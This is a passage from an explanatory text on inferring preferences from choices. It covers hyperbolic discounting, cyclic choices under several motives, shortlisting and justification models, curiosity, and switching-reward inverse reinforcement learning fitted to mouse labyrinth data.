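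Once she reaches the shop door, the two accounts differ on whether a companion should insist on walking past. If discounting is the problem and she wants the undiscounted rewards, insisting gains her 8. If resisting temptation itself lowers her utility, insisting leaves her with 9 instead of 10. Suggesting the other street at the start is better on both accounts, provided that it isn't much longer. If she wants the immediate pleasure for its own sake, rather than it distorting her choice, the analyst has to include it in her reward function as a separate motive. This leaves open whether a helper should follow her reflective or her tempted preference.

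Ericson and Laibson suggest telling the accounts apart by asking her in advance what she would want to do in a particular situation, while making clear that her answer does not bind her. For example, the analyst could ask her at breakfast what she would want to do if she were outside the doughnut shop at noon. If she discounts hyperbolically, she will say that she would want to walk on, because at breakfast the café still seems better. If resisting is costly and she knows it, she will say that she would want to go in. But if she underestimates the cost, as Alice does, she will also say that she would want to walk on, so that answer is weaker evidence than saying she would want to go in.

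## Modelling several motives in one choice

Someone who knows the facts, plans ahead and resists temptation can still choose in a cycle if she wants several things at once. Suppose the woman cares about convenience, cost and safety. A taxi comes to her door, the bicycle is next door and the bus stop is a walk away. The bicycle is free, the bus costs £2 and the taxi costs £15. She thinks the bus is the safest and the bicycle the most dangerous.

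| Motive | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Taxi | Bicycle | Bus |
| Cost | Bicycle | Bus | Taxi |
| Safety | Bus | Taxi | Bicycle |

Suppose she chooses whichever of two options is better on more of these motives. She then chooses the taxi over the bicycle for convenience and safety, the bicycle over the bus for convenience and cost, and the bus over the taxi for cost and safety. Each motive gives a consistent ranking, but no single ranking fits all her choices.

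Condorcet's three people produce the same cycle, but each has only one ranking. When choices come from a mixture of rankings, the three choice shares add up to at most 2. The woman applies all three motives every time, so each of her shares is 1 and the total is 3. Even if she sometimes made mistakes, the total could easily stay above 2.

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used experimental evidence to argue that in many economic situations utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately. He asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students preferred the first to the second, the second to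 the third, and the third to the first, as they would if they always chose the partner who was better on more qualities. None chose in the opposite cycle, although random answers would produce both cycles about equally often. The other 45 students chose consistently, so counting qualities describes only a minority of the students.

### Adding motives up or counting them

The simplest way to combine motives is a *weighted sum*. The analyst scores each option on each motive, multiplies each score by the motive's weight and adds up the results. If the best option on a motive scores 2, the middle one 1 and the worst 0, and all three motives have equal weight, then the taxi, the bicycle and the bus each total 3 and the woman is indifferent. If cost counts double, the bicycle scores 5, the bus 4 and the taxi 3. Any set of weights gives each option one number, so the weighted sum is a single reward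 function. It therefore rules out cycles, as well as preferences between two options that reverse when a third appears.

Majority rule can produce cycles because it ignores how much better one option is than another. The £13 difference between the bus and the taxi counts for no more than the short walk to fetch the bicycle. The rule also doesn't determine which option the woman chooses when all three are available, since each loses to one of the others.

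*Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues, 2022) studies a version that covers longer menus. A person is willing to choose an option only if it ranks first on more than half of her motives, and if no option does, she chooses nothing. Under this rule, the woman would stay at home when all three options were available. People do sometimes behave like this. Alcantud and colleagues retell how the economist Thomas Schelling found two attractive encyclopedias in a shop, couldn't decide between them and bought neither, although he would happily have bought one if it had been the only one there.

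An option that comes top on a motive still comes top when other options are removed from the menu. So if a person would choose something from a long menu, she must also be willing to choose it from a shorter one that still includes it. If an analyst sees the woman choose in the cycle and then take any of the three when all are available, this version of majority rule is wrong. Alcantud and colleagues also prove that the restrictions on her choices are the same whether an option needs the support of one motive, half of them or nine-tenths, as long as the analyst can assume as many motives as needed. The analyst therefore cannot tell from her choices alone how much agreement among her motives she requires.

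### Screening options before choosing

Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, describe a person who uses one motive to draw up a shortlist and another to choose from it. Suppose a traveller rejects any hotel that costs over £40 more than another, then takes the most comfortable of those left. Three hotels cost £200, £160 and £130, and the more expensive ones are more comfortable. She takes the £200 hotel over the £160 one, and the £160 hotel over the £130 one, because neither price gap is over £40. But she takes the £130 hotel over the £200 one, because that gap is £70.

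When all three hotels are available, she rejects the £200 one for its price and takes the £160 one for its comfort. She prefers the £200 hotel to the £160 one when those are the only two, so she could take the £160 hotel only if she had already rejected the £200 one. Only a comparison with the £130 hotel could have led her to reject it, so the analyst can infer that she made that comparison first.

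Shortlisting cannot explain why someone would reject an option from the full menu if she picks it over each of the others in pairs. Any option that made her reject it from the full menu would also beat it in a pair. Manzini and Mariotti show that shortlisting fits a set of choices exactly when two conditions hold. If a person picks the same option from two menus, she must also pick it from the combined menu. And if she picks one option over another both in a pair and from a longer menu, she cannot pick the other from any part of the longer menu that includes both. They also show that shortlisting can produce some preference reversals over time, so a reversal does not prove hyperbolic discounting.

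People may also reject options that they cannot justify. *A Model of Justification* (Ridout, 2020) describes a person who has one stable ranking but takes only options that she thinks a good and reasonable person might choose. Ridout applies this model to a 1979 experiment in which people chose between two rooms where films were playing, one empty and one with a person in a wheelchair. People typically chose the empty room when the films were different but not when they were the same. Someone who wanted to avoid the person in the wheelchair could use her taste in films as an excuse only when the films differed.

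Such a person's choices can form a cycle. She might prefer watching film 1 alone to film 2 alone, and film 2 alone to film 1 with the stranger. Yet she might choose film 1 with the stranger over film 1 alone because she would be ashamed not to. An analyst who recorded only the films would conclude that she liked whichever one was playing in the room without the stranger.

If a need for excuses explains these choices, people should behave more selfishly when they feel less responsible for the result. Ridout cites a 2010 study in which people made blatantly selfish decisions when an agent carried them out. In a 2016 study, people were supposed to pick the funniest joke, and the jokes' writers could bribe them. The bribes affected their choices only if they saw them before judging the jokes, which suggests that they had to persuade themselves that the joke that paid more was funnier.

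### When the menu changes the ranking

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) model a person who has several rankings and uses different ones for different menus. They borrow an example from Luce and Raiffa (1957) about a diner who picks chicken when a restaurant offers only steak and chicken, but picks steak when it also offers frog's legs. She may think a kitchen that serves frog's legs can be trusted to cook steak well. Two rankings explain her choices, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

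Neither a weighted sum nor majority rule can explain her switch to steak. Shortlisting can't explain it either if she would also take chicken over frog's legs, because she would then choose chicken over each of the other two dishes when offered only that pair.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a person who does whatever is most moral unless it would harm her too much, in which case she does what is best for herself. Her choices may not fit any single ranking, because adding a very moral option that would harm her too much can make her switch from the moral choice to the selfish one. If she instead does whatever is most moral as long as it is moral enough, and otherwise does what is best for herself, a single ranking fits her choices. It puts the sufficiently moral options on top, in order of morality, and the rest below them, in order of self-interest. A person can therefore have several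 motives and still choose consistently.

### How many motives are too many?

An analyst who can invent a new ranking for every menu can explain any set of choices that picks one option from each menu. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough, where N is the number of options. With ten options, for example, nine rankings are enough for all 1,013 menus that contain at least two of them.

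To construct the rankings, the analyst takes an option that the person does not choose from the full menu and calls it b. For every other option, the analyst writes a ranking with that option first and b second. If the person picks something other than b from a menu, the ranking with her choice first explains it. If she picks b, the menu is not the full one, so some other option is missing. The ranking with that missing option first explains her choice, because b comes second.

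Suppose the woman chooses in the cycle and takes the taxi when all three options are available. Two rankings together can explain this. One is taxi, bicycle, bus, and the other, which she uses only when the bicycle is unavailable, is bus, bicycle, taxi. These rankings are exact opposites, so a friend can't learn from them how to help her. There are 24 possible combinations of choices from the full set of three options and its pairs. Two rankings can explain any of them, while a single ranking fits only six.

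Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest judging an explanation by how few rankings it needs. They prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the proportion of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings falls towards zero. If two rankings explain someone's choices from many options, the fit is unlikely to be luck, but two rankings can explain any choices from three options.

The smallest number of rankings that can explain a person's choices may be a poor guide to their motives. Some people order the second-cheapest wine on a list. Explaining this habit takes four rankings for a list of 16 wines. A simpler explanation is that they want to save money but expect the cheapest wine to be undrinkable. If a voter always picks the candidate in the middle of the left-right spectrum, explaining their choices would take more than 40 rankings for 100 candidates. Kalai and colleagues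 think a better explanation might be that the voter balances two opposing motives in every choice.

Explaining the traveller's choices also takes more rankings than she has motives. Suppose the hotels cost £200, £180 and £160, and she rejects none of them and takes the £200 one. If a £150 hotel opens, she rejects the £200 hotel and takes the £180 one. If a £130 hotel then opens, she rejects the £180 hotel too and takes the £160 one. All three hotels she chose were available every time, so no ranking can explain more than one of these choices. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, 2026) uses an example with the same structure to prove that two menu-dependent rankings cannot always reproduce shortlisting. An analyst who counted rankings would conclude that she had at least three motives, when she has only two, price and comfort.

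Other rules for combining motives can be just as flexible. Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen studied a broad class of rules for combining the values from several motives, where the rule may depend on the menu. They measure how irrational a set of choices looks by counting violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives. If rescaling the values doesn't affect the rule, about five motives per violation are almost always enough to explain the choices. An analyst who allows ten motives can therefore expect to explain most choice patterns that contain one or two violations. The analyst needs to limit the number of motives before seeing the choices, and the limit has to be small compared with the number of violations.

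### What a missing motive does

A model with too few motives can also mislead an analyst. Suppose the taxi is ten minutes faster than the bus and costs £13 more. The woman doesn't care about the time, but she would pay £20 to avoid a crowded bus, so she takes the taxi. If the analyst's model includes only time and money, it will imply that she values ten minutes at £13 or more. The analyst might then recommend an express bus that saves ten minutes for an extra £10, but she wouldn't want it because it is just as crowded.

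The model counts her dislike of crowds as a preference for saving time because the less crowded option is also the faster one. If crowding varied from day to day independently of speed and price, leaving it out would make her choices look more random. The analyst would then underestimate β, but the inferred trade-off between time and money would be roughly right. A missing motive is most misleading when it always favours the same options as a motive in the model.

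*Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions*, by Domeier, Sachse and Schäfer (2018), suggests that the *sunk-cost effect*, people's tendency to continue with something because they have already invested in it, may come from a motive that the analysis leaves out. In an experiment with 106 people, participants could win money by testing either their own solution or an alternative with a better chance of winning. Most chose their own. An analyst who assumed they wanted only money would call this a mistake, but Domeier and colleagues argue that participants were also satisfying a need to feel competent.

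The choice alone does not show that participants wanted to feel competent, since they may have trusted their own solution more than the stated odds. Encouraging them to reflect on their decision made no difference, which fits either explanation. A further experiment could help distinguish the two by offering people a solution that they had paid for but somebody else had developed. If they want to feel competent, they should give it up more easily than one they developed themselves.

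### Curiosity and reward

Someone may try an unfamiliar restaurant even though she expects a worse meal there, because she wants to find out what it is like. Konaka and Naoki (2023), in *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors*, model this with

value of an option = expected reward + c × expected information

where c is the strength of her curiosity and the expected information is how much she expects the result to change her beliefs. Suppose the familiar restaurant has an expected reward of 0.6 and nothing left to teach her, while the new one has an expected reward of 0.5 and expected information of 0.3. If c is 1, the new restaurant is worth 0.8 and she will probably go there. If c is 0, it is worth 0.5. If c is −1, she dislikes uncertainty and it is worth only 0.2. An analyst who leaves out curiosity and sees her choose the new restaurant will probably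 conclude that she expects a better meal there.

This is a weighted sum, so it cannot produce a cycle at any one moment. But the person in the model believes that rewards drift over time, so she becomes less certain about an option the longer she ignores it, and she may keep returning to an option she knows is usually worse. The model also lets c change gradually from one choice to the next.

In one of Konaka and Naoki's simulations, one option always gave a reward and the other did so half the time. A very curious agent with no desire for reward preferred the uncertain option, because it could learn nothing from a certain reward. In a second task, where the alternative never gave a reward, the same agent again preferred the uncertain option. An observer who saw only the second task would think the agent wanted rewards.

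Konaka and Naoki then inferred a real rat's curiosity from 390 choices between two options whose chances of a reward occasionally changed suddenly. For each choice, their method estimated what the rat believed about each option, how confident it was and how curious it was. The estimated curiosity was negative almost throughout, meaning that the rat tended to avoid the option it was less sure about, even when this somewhat lowered its expected reward. Its curiosity rose when the chances of a reward changed.

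Konaka and Naoki compared this account with two others. In the first, they held curiosity constant and let the desire for reward vary, and the rat sometimes seemed to lose nearly all interest in rewards. They rejected this alternative because the rat had gone without food before the task. In the second, a standard learning model with no curiosity, the rat's choices seemed to become more random when the chances changed. They acknowledge that any of these models can fit the choices if the analyst lets one of its settings vary over time, so a good fit is not enough to choose between them. The rat's hunger does not rule out the account in which its choices became more random.

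A rat that habitually repeats its last choice would also mostly pick the option it knew better, so it might appear to have negative curiosity. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving the rat information about an option without letting it choose that option. If the rat dislikes uncertainty, it should then become more willing to choose the option, but habit alone would not produce this change.

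### Information and variety

In *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation*, Vidal, Damiani and colleagues (2025) added several motives to a model of how people spend a limited budget. Forty people played a game in which they repeatedly bought 100 apricots from one of 20 suppliers and tried to get as many good ones as possible. Before each purchase, they could spend coins to sample apricots from suppliers of their choice, but they saw the results only after choosing all their samples. They could also skip sampling and pick a supplier at random. Each person played 18 blocks of 10 or 20 purchases, with an average of two, three or four coins per purchase.

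On average, 25% of the apricots were good for half the participants and 75% for the other half. Someone who cared only about getting good apricots should nearly always have spent the same number of coins on every purchase, except when good apricots were rare and there were only two coins per purchase. The best strategy then was to skip some purchases and usually spend three coins on the others, which gave about 34.3 good apricots per purchase instead of 33.0.

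Participants departed from the even amount on 40% of purchases, compared with about 17% for someone who maximised good apricots. This variation lost them only about 3% of their good apricots on average, so they had little reason to stop.

Vidal and colleagues tried to explain the extra variation by supposing that participants maximised

expected good apricots + a × information − s × share of purchases skipped + v × variety

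where a, s and v are the weights of the added motives. The measure of information that fitted best was the chance that one supplier would stand out as the best in the sample. The penalty for skipping represents a dislike of leaving the choice of supplier to chance. Variety is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of purchases on which a participant spends a particular number of coins. It is zero if she always spends the same number and rises as she spreads her purchases over more amounts.

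When good apricots were common, the best model included all three added motives. When they were rare, the information term was unnecessary, perhaps because a good supplier was easy to spot. Models without the variety term fitted poorly in both cases. Models without the reward term also fitted worse, so participants seemed to want good apricots.

These results are weaker evidence about motives than they may appear. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each block, sometimes to as few as ten purchases. The penalty for skipping also fell when participants had more coins per purchase. If the penalty measured a stable dislike of leaving things to chance, it should have stayed about the same, so it may partly reflect something else.

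There is a more basic problem with variety. If someone maximises this formula, the probability that she spends a given number of coins is proportional to

exp((value of spending that many coins − cost of using them up) ÷ v)

This is the Boltzmann formula with β equal to 1/v, so the model cannot distinguish a participant who enjoys variety from one who makes random errors.

Vidal and colleagues argue that the variation was at least partly deliberate. When participants skipped sampling, they still had coins left 84% of the time, and they spent more on the purchase just after a low-spending one than on the purchase just before it. This suggests they were saving coins for later. But someone who underspends by accident also has more coins left for the next purchase. A better test would have participants write out their spending for a whole block in advance and give them time to correct it. Their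 plans should still be uneven if they wanted variety, but closer to the plan that earns the most apricots if they had been making errors.

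## Modelling motives that change over time

People's choices also vary from day to day because their motives change. Suppose the woman cycles every Tuesday in spring and takes taxis from June onwards. She may always have wanted to avoid exhaustion, and cycling in the heat exhausts her. She may alternate between wanting to save money and wanting comfort, and have mostly wanted comfort since June. Or she may have permanently stopped liking cycling.

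A cool week in July would help to tell these explanations apart. If the heat put her off, she should cycle that week. If she moves between two motives, she will probably cycle again at some point, but we couldn't predict when from the weather. If she has lost her taste for cycling, she will keep taking taxis.

### Wants that depend on the body

An animal that drinks only when it is thirsty can have the same preferences throughout. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, a theory that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed in the 2010s, the body has target levels of water, food and so on. The reward for an action is how much closer it brings the body to those targets.

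Suppose an animal's target water level is 10, each drink adds 3, and the reward for a drink is the amount by which it reduces the squared distance from the target. At a level of 4, a drink reduces the squared distance from 36 to 9, so the reward is 27. At 8, it falls only from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. At 10, a drink takes the animal past its target, and the reward is −9. An analyst who recorded only the drinks might think that the animal had gone from liking water to disliking it. If the state includes the water level, one fixed reward function covers all three cases.

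Biologists use the same idea in models of *state-dependent foraging*. For example, a small bird might need 10 units of energy at dusk to survive a winter night and have time to visit one more bush. One bush reliably holds 3 units, while another holds either 6 or nothing, with equal probability. If the bird has 8 units, it should visit the reliable bush, which guarantees its survival. If it has 5, the reliable bush would leave it 2 short, so it should gamble on the other. The bird may look cautious one evening and reckless the next, but both choices follow from the same reward function, which is 1 for surviving and 0 for dying.

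As with the redescriptions that worried Broome, an analyst could explain any change in behaviour by inventing a hidden appetite that rose and fell at the right times. The explanation is more convincing if the analyst can measure or change the bodily state behind the appetite. For example, if an animal goes to the water because it is thirsty, giving it a drink beforehand should keep it away.

### A hidden motive

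When nobody can measure the bodily state, or the person switches motives for some other reason, the analyst can treat the active motive as hidden. In a *switching-reward* model, the person has a few motives, each with its own reward function, and only one is active at a time. After each choice, the person switches to another motive with some probability.

An animal that chooses eight times between food (F) and water (W) might produce the record FFFFWWWW or FWFWFWFW. Both records contain four of each, so an analyst who fits one fixed reward function and ignores the order will conclude from either one that the animal is indifferent. A fixed 50:50 chooser produces any particular record of eight choices with probability 0.5⁸, or 0.0039.

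Now suppose the animal has a food motive and a water motive, which are equally likely at the start. The animal chooses what the active motive favours 90% of the time, and the motive has a 0.1 chance of switching between one choice and the next. The most likely way to produce FFFFWWWW is four choices under the food motive, one switch, and four choices under the water motive. This has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9⁸ × 0.9⁶ × 0.1, or 0.0114. Adding the probabilities of every other sequence of motives that could have produced the record raises the total to 0.0148.

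The alternating record is much less likely, because either the motive must switch seven times in a row or the animal must repeatedly choose against its active motive.

| Model | FFFFWWWW | FWFWFWFW |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 50:50 chooser | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |
| Two motives, 0.1 chance of a switch | 0.0148 | 0.00015 |
| Two motives, 0.9 chance of a switch | 0.0002 | 0.107 |

With a 0.1 chance of a switch, the two-motive model makes the first record 3.8 times as probable as the 50:50 chooser does. For the second record, the 50:50 chooser gives the higher probability, by a factor of 25. But this result depends on how long motives last. If they nearly always switch, as in the last row, the two-motive model explains the alternation far better than the 50:50 chooser does.

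The first record doesn't prove that the animal switched motives either. Suppose it is 4 units short of both food and water, each choice supplies 1 unit, and the rewards are homeostatic. The first meal is worth 16 − 9 = 7, the next three are worth 5, 3 and 1, and the drinks are worth the same. If food and water are side by side and the animal is slightly impatient, it does best to meet its larger need each time, so FWFWFWFW is one of its best plans. If each walk between food and water subtracts 2 from the total reward, it does best to eat until it is full and then drink, which gives FFFFWWWW. One fixed reward function therefore explains both records. An experimenter could test this by moving the food and water closer together, which should break up the long runs.

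### Estimating the motives

In practice, the analyst knows neither the motives nor when they changed. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) estimates both using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between the two.

The method starts with guesses for the initial probability of each motive, the probability of each switch between motives, and the reward function for each motive. The Boltzmann formula turns each reward function into a policy. The method then calculates the probability that each motive was active at each choice, given the choices before and after it. With the guesses in the example, the food motive has a probability of about 99% at each of the first three choices in FFFFWWWW and 90% at the fourth. The fourth is less certain because the animal may have already switched motives and then eaten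 once more by mistake.

The analyst then uses these probabilities as weights. The fourth meal counts as 0.9 of a choice under the food motive and 0.1 of a choice under the water motive. Across the whole record, the weights for the food motive add up to 4 choices, 3.87 of them for food, so the estimate of how often this motive leads to food rises from 90% to 97%. The expected number of switches is about 1.04 in seven opportunities, so the estimated chance of a switch rises from 0.1 to 0.15. Where choices have later consequences, the analyst uses IRL to fit each reward function to its weighted choices. The analyst then recalculates the probabilities from the new estimates and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

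The procedure can settle on a poor answer if the first guesses are poor, so running it from several starting points helps. The analyst must also specify the number of motives. Analysts usually try several numbers and compare the results, either on data not used in the fitting or with a score that penalises extra parameters.

### Mice in a labyrinth

Much of the evidence about these methods comes from one experiment, which Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. Mice spent seven hours in the dark, free to roam between their home cage and a labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. Ten were thirsty, and a port at one end point of their labyrinth gave them a drink at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten had not gone without water and had no port.

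Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that motives change smoothly. Each motive is a map that gives every place in the labyrinth a reward, and the mouse's reward function at any moment is a weighted sum of the maps:

reward of a place at time t = w₁(t) × its reward on map 1 + w₂(t) × its reward on map 2 + …

The weights on the reward maps can drift a little each second. Ashwood and colleagues selected 200 similar journeys by the thirsty mice, fitted the model to 160 and tested it on the other 40. Two maps were enough, one with a high reward at the water port and one with a high reward at home. The weight on the water map started high and fell, and after about six seconds home became more rewarding than the water port. For the other mice, they found a home map and an "explore" map, which rewarded many places in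 the labyrinth but not home. In both groups, the model predicted the held-out journeys much better than two methods with a fixed reward function.

Zhu and colleagues think motives change in steps rather than drifting. Their switching model predicted held-out journeys better than the drifting model in both groups of mice, again with two motives in each group. They called the motives "thirsty" and "tired" for the thirsty mice, and "exploring" and "tired" for the others.

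This is weaker evidence for sudden switches than it seems. In a simulated test, Zhu and colleagues' method also did better when both methods were limited to one motive, so neither allowed change. Some of its advantage must come from the way it estimates rewards. The smooth curves that Ashwood and colleagues found are not good evidence of gradual change either, because their method fits the same weight curves to every journey. Suppose that mice switch abruptly from water to home in ten journeys, after 1 second in the first, 2 seconds in the second, and so on up to 10. The fraction of journeys still aimed at water would fall by a tenth each second, so the shared weight on water would decline smoothly even though every switch was abrupt.

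The names given to the motives also go beyond the data. A high reward at home shows that a mouse wants to go there, but not why. Zhu and colleagues call this motive tiredness, while other researchers who used the same recordings describe the mice as returning for shelter. Letting the mice rest beforehand might settle which explanation is right, but putting a nest box deep in the labyrinth would not, since a mouse could sleep there as well as hide.

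### What sets off a switch

In Zhu and colleagues' model, the chance of a switch depends only on which motive is active. But a mouse at the water port has just had a chance to drink, so it should be more likely to switch motives there than halfway down a corridor. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the chance of a switch depend on the mouse's location, and let rewards depend on where the mouse has just been.

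When the method was applied to longer stretches of the thirsty mice's recordings (238 stretches of 500 time points each), three motives fitted best: water, home and exploration. Both additions improved the predictions on held-out data. The method had no information about where the port or the home cage was, yet visits to the port came near the end of the stretches it assigned to the water motive. The third motive may have appeared because of the data rather than the method, since the earlier studies had selected short, similar journeys, which would leave out much of the wandering.

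While exploring, a mouse at the port got a higher reward for leaving (1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for staying (0.4). A mouse arriving from elsewhere got 0.7. The port gave no water for 90 seconds after a drink, so the mouse's recent path is a proxy for whether the port was ready, which the state left out. The differences in reward should therefore not be read as a changing taste for water.

Including history did not always improve predictions. Ke and colleagues also studied mice wandering in an empty arena, with states such as grooming, sniffing and pausing, and described this behaviour with five motives. Letting switches between motives depend on the current state improved the predictions, but letting rewards depend on the previous state made them worse. Ke and colleagues suspect this happened because they merged repeated movements when preparing the data, which made the time between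 steps uneven. For two of the five motives, the inferred rewards correlated at 0.40 and 0.48 with measured levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, which provides a modest check from outside the behavioural data.

A switch may also depend on things that build up over a long time, such as fatigue. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a recurrent neural network to keep a running summary of everything so far and turn it into a probability for each motive. They first tested it on a simulated agent that became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. The network tracked this growing frustration and gave the best predictions, though Zhu and colleagues' method did almost as well.

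On held-out data from the 238 labyrinth recordings, the network's average log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' method. If these are natural logarithms averaged over moves, the network typically assigned a probability of about 52% to the mouse's actual move, compared with about 48% for the other method.

Even this small gain is doubtful because, as Sheng and colleagues describe it, the network's input at each step includes the move that the mouse makes at that step. If one motive always leads left and another always leads right, a network that is given a left move can pick the "left" motive and score perfectly without predicting anything. If Sheng and colleagues calculated the held-out scores with this input, those scores aren't comparable with the scores of a method that has to predict the move without being given it.

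| Method | What changes the active motive | Motives in thirsty mice | Result on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | Weights drift smoothly over time | 2 | Better than two fixed-reward methods |
| Zhu and colleagues | Fixed chance of a switch from each motive | 2 | Better than smooth drift |
| Ke and colleagues | Chance of a switch depends on location | 3 | Better than versions without location or history |
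| Sheng and colleagues | A network summarises the whole past | 3 | −0.65, against −0.73 for Ke and colleagues |

The numbers of motives in the table are partly the researchers' choice. Sheng and colleagues' score kept improving as they added motives, from −0.65 with three to −0.52 with six. They used three because the gains were shrinking, the task had two obvious goals plus exploration, and Ke and colleagues had used three. These reasons are sensible, but they don't show that a mouse has three motives.

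Sheng and colleagues also applied their method to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The method divided the recordings into periods of approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. The operators probably didn't change what they wanted each time the gripper closed, since approaching, grasping and carrying are steps in one plan.

### One motive at a time?

All the switching models assume that only one motive is active at a time. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* that natural behaviour is better described as a changing blend. A mouse grooming its side, for example, combines a grooming pattern with a turning pattern. In recordings of freely moving mice, their method's blends predicted human observers' labels for the behaviour better than three other methods did.

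However, those blends describe movements, and a mouse can turn smoothly even if its goal changed in an instant. Wang and colleagues also analysed the labyrinth recordings, but they divided them into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration before fitting their model, so the results can't show whether changes between the three were gradual. Most of the patterns they found in these recordings mainly served one of the three.

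A switch can also be a change in how an animal pursues the same goal. Zhu and colleagues studied thirsty mice that chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The researchers swapped the spouts once a mouse was choosing well. Models with two and three motives fitted about equally well, and Zhu and colleagues chose the one with three because it was easier to interpret. Under "exploitation", a mouse stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't, and it chose correctly 86% of the time. Under "disengaged", it chose more or less at random after an error and was right 64% of the time. Under "exploration", it tried the other spout whatever had just happened and was right 56% of the time.

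These mice may have wanted water all along. The model's states included the last three choices and their results, so a reward function could reproduce any habit that depended on them, just as using the logarithm of a policy as the reward reproduces that policy. The analyst could equally say that the reward function stayed fixed and the planner changed, which is a very different conclusion about what the mice want.

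### When every step can have its own reward

The methods above keep the number of motives small or make them change slowly. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) explains that without such a limit, the ambiguity of ordinary IRL gets much worse. In ordinary IRL, reward shaping lets the analyst freely pick one number h for each state. If rewards may change at every step, the analyst can pick a new h for every state at every step.

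With ten states, three actions and 50 steps, the analyst has to infer 1,500 rewards, but the policy provides only 1,000 independent numbers, so the analyst can choose the other 500 freely. For example, the analyst could reshape the woman's rewards for cycling and dinner, as before, but only on alternate Tuesdays, and report that she dislikes cycling one week and enjoys it the next. This account would fit her choices exactly as well as one in which her preferences never change.

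Shehab and colleagues propose choosing the explanation with the fewest changes in the reward function. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards to find the longest stretch that one fixed reward function can explain. Where that stretch ends, it marks a change and begins again. They prove that this method always finds the smallest possible number of changes and is efficient.

The proof assumes that the analyst knows the person's policy exactly. To see what happens with limited data, Shehab and colleagues simulated an agent on a 25-square grid whose rewards changed five times in 50 steps. They repeated this with ten sets of rewards.

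| Recorded journeys | Average number of changes found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

The method never found more changes than there were, so a change it reports is worth taking seriously, but with realistic amounts of data it may miss most changes. It needs many journeys partly because it estimates the policy separately for each square at each step. A switching model can work with far fewer because it assumes that the same few motives recur, so each recurrence adds evidence about them. That assumption would be wrong for someone whose wants change permanently.

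Shehab and colleagues also tried requiring all the rewards to be blends of a few maps. This resembles Ashwood and colleagues' model but makes no assumption about how the weights change. When transferred to a grid with new barriers, the inferred rewards predicted the agent's behaviour almost as well as the true rewards did, and better than Ashwood and colleagues' method. For this test, Shehab and colleagues estimated the rewards from the agent's exact policy, which nobody has for a real mouse or person.

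Favouring explanations with few changes of motive still assumes something about the person. The assumption suits someone who changes her mind rarely and completely, but under it a slow loss of interest would appear as one or two sudden breaks.

### Lasting changes

A switching model can represent a lasting change as a switch with no chance of return, but the record may be too short to show whether the old motive comes back. Zhu and colleagues' thirsty mice seldom returned to seeking water within a journey once they had headed home, so an analyst who saw only one journey might conclude that they had lost interest in water. Yet each mouse made over a hundred journeys that night. Similarly, two months of taking taxis is too short a record to show whether the woman has given up cycling for good.

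She might also have learned something, for instance that a junction on the route is dangerous. That would be an update in Russell's sense, with her underlying wants unchanged. She should then start cycling again if she hears that the council has rebuilt the junction. If cycling itself no longer appeals to her, the news should make no difference. If somebody set out to change her tastes, we also have to ask whether the new ones should count.

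Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod argued in *Coping with Complexity* (1984) that an agent with wrong beliefs about the world can do better if its utility changes with experience. This holds even when we judge the results by the agent's original goal, which it may seem to abandon when its basic wants change.

Suppose a baker cares only about how much bread she makes. Working late lets her make 2 extra loaves, but it tires her, so she makes 3 fewer the next day. She knows about the extra loaves but blames the flour for the next day's drop, so she works late every evening and loses a loaf each time. Then a few unexpectedly good mornings after early nights make her enjoy resting for its own sake. Once she values an evening's rest at more than 2 loaves, she stops working late and makes one more loaf per day. She is still wrong about the flour, but her desire to rest makes up for the mistake.

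Correcting her beliefs would work at least as well. The argument matters for bounded agents, which may be unable to work out what is going on. It also depends on experience changing what she wants in a useful way. A lucky run of good mornings after late nights could have given her a taste for overwork instead.

An analyst who watched the baker after the change would correctly infer that she likes to rest. A friend who knew only her original goal might see the early nights as a lapse and talk her back into working late. She would then end up with one loaf fewer a day.

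## Modelling goals nested inside plans

People do many things, such as grasping an object with a robot arm, only because they are steps in a plan. A simple reward model can often avoid treating these steps as things people want for their own sake. If a woman walks to a cash machine and then to a market that takes only cash, her wish to reach the market explains the whole walk, because the best route includes the cash machine.

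The simple model goes wrong when a better plan was available. Suppose a market has its own cash machine, but a shopper always uses the one outside her office, ten minutes in the other direction. An analyst who assumes she compared every route will infer that she likes being near her office. But she may have learned years ago to get cash there, so her detour is weak evidence that she likes the office or dislikes the machine in the market.

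### What an option is

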